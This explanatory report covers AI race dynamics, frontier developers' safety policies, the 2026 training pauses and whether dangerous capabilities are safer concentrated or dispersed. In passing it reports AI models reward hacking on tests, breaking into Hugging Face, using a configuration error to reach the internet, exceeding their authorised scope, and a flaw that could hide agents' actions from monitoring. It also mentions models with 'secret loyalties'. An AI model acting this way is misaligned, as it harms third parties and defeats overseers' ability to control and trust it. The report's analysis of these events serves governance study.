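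Other safety work makes a product better. Customers who pay for finished work and safety researchers both want to prevent *reward hacking*, which means exploiting gaps in a test to get a high score without doing the task. The testing company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models came first on another test, which measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Companies in the same race therefore differ greatly in which faults they fix, and competition doesn't push them all to the same low standard.

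### Who suffers from an accident?

In the 2013 model, a disaster is equally bad for every team. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety procedures. Putting that assumption into the two-team calculation changes the answer. A rival that accepts defeat now gets 1 − e whether the leader succeeds or fails, so it holds back as long as s − d is no more than 1 − e. The leader can therefore choose

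s = d + 1 − e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, its safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Accepting defeat has become more attractive, because the loser no longer suffers from the winner's mistakes.

Most accidents so far fall between the two assumptions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, they harmed another company, but OpenAI also had to investigate, repair its systems and explain itself in public. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. A developer that bears more of the damage itself has more reason to be careful, even in a close race. An accident that harmed everyone, such as a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen, would be closer to the 2013 model.

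Personal risk does not always make people cautious, though. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but they also added to the participant's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The paper concludes that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as attitudes to risk, could drive unsafe choices. A short game between pairs is weak evidence of how a company with a safety team and a board would decide, but fear of falling behind is also a common worry about AI developers.

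### Is a lopsided race safer?

The two-team formula implies that a longer lead is always at least as safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks, and find that the effect of a lead depends on how capable the follower is and how hostile the two states are. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. In these cases the danger comes when the race is close, as in the 2013 model. But a capable follower facing a very hostile leader may take the risk while it is still behind.

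For AI developers, this suggests that a wide lead over commercial competitors is safer than a wide lead over a hostile state. A company that is a year behind can still sell to customers who don't need the best model. But a government that expects its enemy to use AI against it may think a dangerous system is better than none, and falling further behind could make it more desperate.

### Speed and quality in structural biology

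Science offers better data on the effects of racing than AI does. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who use X-rays to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The databank that provided the earlier count of duplicated discoveries also records when a team collected its data, when it deposited the structure, and how well the structure fits the data. This let Hill and Stein measure the quality of the work separately from the importance of the protein.

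They began with 128,876 structures from 1971 to 2018 and narrowed these to 20,434, mainly by keeping only the first structure of each protein and dropping papers that described more than one structure. Their model predicts that teams will rush their work on promising proteins, which attract more competitors. They could not observe how much competition a team expected, so they again used predicted citations to measure a protein's promise. To test the prediction, they compared structures at the 90th percentile of this measure with those at the 10th.

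| Outcome | Promising proteins compared with unpromising ones |
|---|---|
| Chance of being in a race with another team | About 4 percentage points higher, from a base of about 6% |
| Time from data collection to deposit | About 2.5 months shorter, or 11% |
| Quality | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

The difference in quality could also arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Larger structures tend to have lower quality, but when Hill and Stein accounted for size, the difference shrank by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups had less reason to worry about being first, since about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. As proteins became more promising, quality fell less steeply in these groups' work than in other scientists' work.

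In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists from several fields said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks on a project they believed was very competitive. This is direct evidence that competition causes rushing, although the experiment measured only what scientists said they would do.

The evidence for lower quality is stronger than the evidence for faster work. When Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead researcher, the difference in quality was still about half a standard deviation, but the difference in time fell to about a month and a half and was no longer statistically significant.

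Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Assuming about $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, which is more than it would have cost for the first teams to slow down.

These results apply only loosely to AI. The promising proteins were only four percentage points more likely to be in a race, so the 0.7 standard deviations do not measure the effect of adding one rival. The pressure could be stronger in AI, because nearly every important capability has several developers working on it. It could also be weaker, because biologists compete mainly for credit, which goes to the first team, while an AI company can earn money from a model that arrives second and keep improving it after release. The most important difference is that another laboratory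 can redo a poor protein structure, but nobody can undo a cyberattack or recall the weights of an open model.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out what safeguards a model needs if it could cause severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risk has really changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, conclude that weaker requirements would not make severe harm significantly more likely overall, and keep its safeguards more protective even then. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

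There is a reasonable case for a rule that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards when anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. In that situation, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm but still inconvenience legitimate customers. However, if several companies adopt the same rule, one careless developer can lower the standard for all of them, because each may relax its safeguards until it is only slightly more protective than the worst. OpenAI would also be judging for itself whether the added risk was small, at a time when it was losing customers to the rival.

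Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This matches the race model, in which a leader can put more into safety when its lead is longer. A company that pauses alone may also lose its position without delaying the danger much, as in the earlier example where one of five developers stops.

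However, this rule makes a company least likely to pause when the race is close, as it usually has been since 2024. Even a pause that hardly delays rivals can prevent accidents with the company's own models, like those at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, which involved no competitor. Although a rival's progress is a good reason to doubt that a pause will stop a capability from spreading, it is a much weaker reason to train a model that might break out of its test environment.

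OpenAI's position changed after the Hugging Face incident. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical threshold for hacking ability. In September, OpenAI promised to respond to any unacceptable safety risk, if necessary by slowing or stopping systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. The promise has no exception for rivals, but OpenAI decides which risks are unacceptable.

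### The pauses of 2026

Companies sometimes pause important training runs despite competition. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside hacking tests.

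OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped both training its most capable models and using them internally. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, so repairing it also protected people with no connection to OpenAI.

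OpenAI decided for itself when the systems were safe enough. In late October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

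The company also gave up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters cited. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company was holding back. By then OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which later solved AISI's hardest hacking test. Customers therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a new model, and the one they got had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests.

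OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about half the median lead on Epoch AI's index, which is a significant delay in a close race. OpenAI also says that its new requirements slow its releases. These include *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training.

Even so, the pauses are weak evidence about how competition affects caution in ordinary times. All followed incidents, some of which had become public and damaged the companies' reputations. Axios reported that OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have acted on them if its rivals had been a year behind. The pauses are consistent with the version of the race model in which a developer bears part of the damage itself, but they don't show that a company would stop for a danger that had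 not yet damaged its reputation.

### Can competitors slow down together?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to take more precautions than each would choose alone. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking AI companies to cooperate in slowing the progress of the most powerful models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

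ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that the leading companies could use stricter safety rules to protect their lead, because they would be setting the standards for everyone else. His objection has some force, since an agreement to slow down also keeps the competitors in their current order.

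Such an agreement may also be illegal. Lawyers have warned that US courts could treat coordination between the largest AI companies as a restriction of output, which competition law forbids. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for safety work, but OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, thought none was needed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead. The race model supports part of his reasoning, because an agreement among American companies does not bind a capable rival outside it. The model also implies that the same companies will take fewer precautions if they believe that rival is close behind.

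A law could bind every company in a country, so a careful developer would not fall behind domestic competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI supports two proposals in the US Congress. One, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. The other, still in preparation in September, would let the commerce secretary test new models before release.

Any agreement needs a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting *embedded evaluators*, independent specialists who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model during training, talk to staff, and verify whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Competition may have helped here,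 since a company looks worse for refusing evaluators when its rival has just agreed to admit them.

The two companies have carried out these promises unevenly. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed later in September.

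There is little sign yet that the call to slow down has slowed anyone for long. In a separate review, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The review is weak evidence about the effect of Amodei's essay, because he published it while METR was still carrying out the review. He had also asked for a joint slowdown, and a company can sincerely want one while refusing to slow down alone and fall behind.

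Anthropic removed a lot from METR's report before publication. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder for others to check.

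## Is a dangerous capability safer with few holders or many?

If the leading AI companies agreed to slow down together, they would also stay in the lead, as Gomez complained. That drawback may be acceptable if a dangerous capability is safer when few actors hold it (*concentration*) than when many do (*dispersal*). Concentration leaves fewer people who could misuse the capability or have an accident with it, but dispersal makes it harder for one holder to dominate everyone else.

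### The case for few holders

Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. He thinks attackers would have destroyed many cities, and governments would have had to confiscate ordinary materials and search people's homes. He considers the world lucky, because physicists did not know in advance that bombs would be hard to make.

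Bostrom's argument has three premises. First, some people, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Second, a future technology may give individuals or small groups the power to do it. Third, governments can't reliably stop them, because police can't watch everyone and no institution can make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world greatly improves its policing and cooperation. He defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

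AI fits the second premise because using a model is much cheaper than creating it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that many more people can therefore afford to misuse a frontier model than to build one. In one of their examples of rapid spread, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers in February 2023, and users posted them on several websites within a week. An outside group took longer, about two years, to openly reproduce DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold 2. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical.

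"Frontier AI Regulation" proposes safety standards for frontier developers, a duty to register and report, and possibly licences. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could gain from rules that smaller competitors find expensive. But the paper would apply these rules only to the most capable models, and it describes open release in general as an important public good.

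A modest cut in the number of holders may achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would remove only 5% or 10% of the risk from easy mass destruction, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose that the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold ranges between one and a million. Going from 10,000 willing attackers to 5,000 makes a difference only if the number needed lies between those two figures, and the chance of that is

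log₁₀ 2 / 6 ≈ 5%

Cutting the number of attackers from 10,000 to ten changes the outcome half the time. If attackers are a fixed share of users, a developer gains little safety by cutting its users from a million to half a million, but may gain a lot by admitting only a thousand.

More holders also means more chances of an accident. In 1954, American physicists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Even an expert programme can make a serious mistake, and ten programmes testing similar bombs would have had more opportunities to make one.

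Agreements are easier to reach and check among few parties. If every holder has to monitor every other, going from five holders to 50 raises the number of pairs from ten to 1,225.

But a few holders can still go to war with each other. Bostrom also describes technologies that would tempt powerful states to strike first, which could happen with only two states. His remedy for easy mass destruction is dangerous too. He says a general defence would require constant surveillance of the whole world, but a government that could use it to stop every terrorist could probably also stop all its opponents.

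### The case for many holders

Coups have usually needed willing soldiers and officials, and enough refusals could stop them. AI systems that could do these people's work might remove this obstacle. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a sole developer would be well placed to exploit this because no competitor would have comparable AI and the developer would not have to sell its best systems to keep up. Such a developer could also more easily give its models a *secret loyalty*, where they appear to serve their users but secretly serve one person or group, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to discover this.

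The argument for many holders depends on how much power the capability gives. OpenAI was the only developer with a model as capable as GPT-4 for almost a year, and it gained customers but nothing close to control of a government. A developer that spent a year as the only holder of AI that can do most of the work of an army or a research laboratory could gain far more power. The argument also assumes that other holders would resist an attempt to seize power, but they might join it.

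Another reason to give many people access is that defenders can use the capability too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this view d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, 2025). He wants to speed up technology in general, but above all the technologies that help people protect themselves. Bostrom supports a similar approach, *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first if possible. But he thinks that if attacking remains much easier than defending, this only delays the danger.

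Outsiders also need some access to check a company's claims. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), treats openness about source code, scientific methods, safety techniques and an organisation's goals as separate choices. He expects openness about safety techniques and goals to help. Openness about code and science could make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI, but it could also make the race so close that any developer who took time for precautions would lose. He therefore favours letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans without necessarily giving them the technology.

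In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators, which is close to this proposal, but the evaluators need the host company's permission to publish, as the cuts to METR's report showed.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple sum shows how the two dangers can pull in opposite directions. Let n be the number of holders. Suppose that each has a probability a of causing a catastrophe through misuse or accident, and that the risk from concentrated power is b when there is one holder and shrinks in proportion as holders are added. The total risk is roughly

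a·n + b/n

These are the results for b = 10% and two values of a:

| Number of holders | Total risk if a = 1% | Total risk if a = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 32 | 32% | 0.6% |

The total is lowest when n is √(b/a), which is about three holders in the first case and about 32 in the second. Because of the square root, making each holder a hundred times safer raises the best number only tenfold. (Adding probabilities counts some catastrophes twice, so the total for 32 holders in the first case should be about 28%.)

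The sum assumes that all holders are equally risky, but who they are can matter more than how many there are. If nine careful holders each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless tenth has a 5% chance, their combined risk is about 5.9%. Removing the reckless holder cuts it to about 0.9%, while removing a careful one only cuts it to about 5.8%.

The calculation also leaves out any improvement in defence. If wider access taught defenders enough to cut the risk from each holder from 1% to 1%/√n, where n is the number of holders, the best number would rise from three to about seven, and the total risk would then be about 4%.

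The number of developers is also different from the number of users. If a single company sells access to a million customers, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe with its model, the combined chance is about 10%. Two more companies selling to the same customers with equally good safeguards would add little to this risk, but they would reduce the first company's power. One company that published its weights would remove the safeguards for everyone. Tight control over users is therefore possible with several developers and can be almost absent with only one.

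Finally, the formula has no place for the option of zero holders. If any developer that builds a sufficiently powerful AI is likely to lose control of it, one holder is already too many. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, take this position for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of the present course. They compare four futures:

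| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt to frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project that aims to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States slow each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher think that moving from private companies to a national project would greatly reduce misuse, but would make war and dictatorship more likely and leave the risk of losing control as high as before. They base these ratings on judgement. Forethought's researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so they give the number of developers more weight than Barnett and Scher do.

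### Why the answer depends on the kind of attack

The *offence–defence balance* is how hard it is to cause damage with a technology compared with preventing that damage. Suppose a thousand more people get access to a dangerous model, and one is an attacker while the other 999 are defenders. The defenders' greater numbers help a lot if one defender's work can protect everyone. But if each protection needs its own factory or years of testing, the one attacker may matter more than all the defenders.

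Software is closer to the first situation, because a programmer who repairs a flaw can send the repair to every user at almost no cost, even if many are slow to install it. Serious attacks occurred in the first three months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but organisations could still repair flaws and restore their systems.

This is fairly good evidence that many people can hold today's hacking capabilities without disaster, provided that defenders get them first. Defenders could fare worse with old industrial equipment, which owners may be unable to update without shutting down a factory. They could also lose ground as models improve, because a model that finds flaws faster than people can repair them favours attackers until AI can speed up the repairs as well.

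In biology, defence is much slower. Scientists designed one of the COVID-19 vaccines within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but no country authorised a fully tested one until December. AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only those few days, because trials and manufacturing took nearly all the time. For this reason, Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive acceleration can work. Some technologies, particularly biological weapons, seem to them much easier to attack with than to defend against.

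There is less evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be at least as deadly. To use one as a weapon, someone would still have to make and deliver it. FAR.AI's safeguard tests also covered biological threats, but they measured whether models would answer harmful questions, not how much the answers would help someone in a laboratory.

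Weaker evidence about biological capabilities doesn't make them safer to release. If an open release of a hacking model goes badly, governments and companies can learn from the first attacks and repair most of the damage. With an engineered pathogen, the first clear evidence that the release was a mistake could be a pandemic, so it is reasonable to demand more evidence of safety before a model with strong biological capabilities becomes widely available.

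Controls can also apply to the physical step instead of the AI model. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Researchers everywhere could still get DNA, but the companies could check each order. If such checks worked in every country, there would be less need to restrict AI models. But one unmonitored supplier could defeat them, and they would not protect against an attack that used a natural pathogen.

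For some capabilities, the greater danger is that too few people hold them. Software that could monitor a whole population or command an army of robots would be of limited use to a lone criminal, but it could keep a dictator in power. For such software, the earlier illustration's 1% risk per holder would be much too high and its 10% risk from concentrated power perhaps too low, so the best number of holders would be larger.

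### Should there be one Western project?

Some proposals would merge the companies developing AGI in the United States and allied countries into a single project. Forethought compares this with keeping several projects and concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, but that merging is probably harmful because it concentrates power.

Forethought expects a merger to reduce racing less than it first appears. Western companies would no longer compete with each other, though teams inside the project still might. Even without a merger, companies can compete to look safer, and regulation might curb the worst of the rivalry. The record of these two alternatives in 2026 was mixed. Altman quickly matched Amodei's promise on embedded evaluators, but the White House accord was only voluntary.

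Pooling Western chips in a single project might give the United States a longer lead over China, which it could use for safety work before taking the most dangerous steps. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the model, or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause.

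Forethought distinguishes three ways the project would affect power. The project would no longer have a competitor that could expose its misconduct. Everyone else would probably have worse access to advanced AI, because no rival would offer a better or cheaper product. And the project would work more closely with the US government than several companies could. A government could soften these effects by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting what the project may do. But a monopoly could later persuade the government to drop such rules, whereas a company in a competitive market has to offer good access to survive.

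Information security is the most promising argument for a single project. Suppose five projects each have a 5% chance per year of losing their model's weights to thieves. The chance that at least one does is about 23%. A single project could attract many more attacks and still be safer, as long as its own risk stayed below 23%. It would also have more money for security and closer help from the government. But a very large project would have more buildings and employees for attackers to target, and the government could also help several companies improve their security. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which would have the strongest motive to steal the weights.

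Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on three judgements: that a merger would concentrate power to an extreme degree, that it would probably intensify the race with China, and that governments could make several projects safe enough. Forethought lists the last among the points it could be wrong about, because good regulation is hard in a new field and it may be possible to properly secure only one project. It also says that it has not modelled how the risks of dictatorship compare with those of misaligned AI or widely available weapons.

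Rising training costs may leave room for a few developers instead of one, although people who support a merger sometimes say these costs will make one happen anyway. If training a frontier model costs $10 billion and the market brings in $25 billion, two developers can split the revenue and each make a profit, but a third would push everyone's share below cost. Forethought also suggests ways to keep a leader from pulling too far ahead. One is to make the leader sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best model. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as computing power. If it grew fourfold a year, those projects would never be more than about 20 months behind.

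### Multinational development and the distribution of chips

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, China about 15% and the European Union about 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and China had the equivalent of 231,000. The other six members of the G7 group of rich democracies had the equivalent of 79,000 between them.

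Abecassis and colleagues argue that countries with so few chips face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on American or Chinese AI, the supplier could cut off access, copy their data or keep the best models for itself. If they avoid foreign AI, their economies and armed forces may fall behind. In June 2026, the US government did block foreign access to one model, Claude Fable 5.

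They propose that such countries build frontier models together. The partners would share the cost of chips and data, and might persuade scientists to return home. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes people who have spent their careers in American companies. The European Union plans five data centres with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027.

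Reaching the frontier would still be difficult. By the earlier formula, a developer with the smaller G7 countries' share of chips would be almost two years behind one with the American share, if training compute grew fourfold a year. The same formula puts China 13 months behind, but Epoch AI measures an average lag of seven months. A well-run partnership might also lag less than the formula predicts. But Abecassis and colleagues expect the cost of the leading computing cluster to rise from $3 billion in 2025 to almost $21 billion in 2028. The European Union has committed a little over €20 billion, roughly enough for one cluster at the 2028 price.

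The partners could use open-weight models instead, which would be far cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues doubt this will remain possible, because they expect security agencies to prevent the release of open-weight models once these become dangerous enough. Agencies have not yet done so over hacking capabilities, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed.

A multinational AI project could disperse power or concentrate it, depending on its purpose. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a project and cite the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Airbus gave Europe a competitor to American manufacturers, and an AI project like Airbus would add a frontier developer, with its own chance of accidents and theft. At CERN, many countries share one set of machines that none of them would build alone. An AI project like CERN could replace national projects and give every member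 a say in safety, but only if the United States and China joined or agreed to stop. The proposed partnership is closer to Airbus. Its main aim is to protect the members' independence, and it would not by itself reduce the number of people who could misuse AI.

### What close arrival changes

A capability is much harder to keep in a few hands when several developers reach it at about the same time. Secrecy does not stop others from making the same discovery, as Bostrom notes in discussing dangerous information. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Leading AI developers are seven weeks apart, and comparable open-weight models appear several months later, so a company that keeps a capability to itself usually delays its spread only briefly. Any one of its rivals can end that delay, the problem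 described earlier as the unilateralist's curse.

Governments could keep a capability concentrated for longer by controlling chips. Kembery explains that this has seemed practical because large data centres are hard to hide and few companies can make advanced chips. But such controls weaken as developers learn to train with less computing power. He cites an estimate that the efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8.4 months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls to a tenth in 28 months. The estimate's range is 5.3 to 13 months per doubling, so the fall could take anywhere from 18 to 43 months. Chip controls could therefore keep the number of holders small for perhaps a few years, unless someone steals or publishes a model first.

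Whether a head start is long enough depends on how quickly defences can be put in place. Anthropic's head start of less than five months over GLM-5.3 let defenders repair a good deal of software. Biological defences take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccine took more time than that to be ready, and improving ventilation in public buildings or building new vaccine factories would take much longer still. Limiting a capability to a few developers for a short period can therefore make sense for hacking, but biological capabilities would require a longer period, which is very hard to maintain with the present number of developers.

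Having a handful of developers can avoid much of the danger of having only one or very many, or it can combine the two dangers. In the invented example, five independent developers with a 1% risk each have a total risk of 7%, compared with 11% for a single developer. But if one government could take control of all five, having several developers would not protect against the abuse of power. The total would rise to 15%, with 5% from misuse and accidents and the full 10% from concentrated power, which is worse than with a single developer. A race that made the developers more careless would raise it further. If the five stayed independent and shared enough safety work to halve each one's risk, the total would be 4.5%. The differences between these cases are as large as those between one developer and several, which supports Forethought's view that governments should worry less about the number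 of projects than about how well they are run.

In 2026 the developers were only partly independent. The US government's order on Fable 5 showed how much influence it had over an American company, but it did not control Z.ai or Moonshot. Strong developers in two rival states make it harder for either government to dominate the world through AI, but they also create the situation in which Bostrom expects states to take dangerous risks because they fear each other.

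A few developers could also give different users different levels of access, as Anthropic did by selling Fable 5 to the public and reserving Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. This equips many defenders without giving every attacker the full capability, and competition between several such developers would limit the power of each. Restricting access stops working for any capability that one of them releases with open weights. Developers can't easily solve this by leaving hacking ability out of their open models, because, as AISI found, much of it comes from general programming skill.
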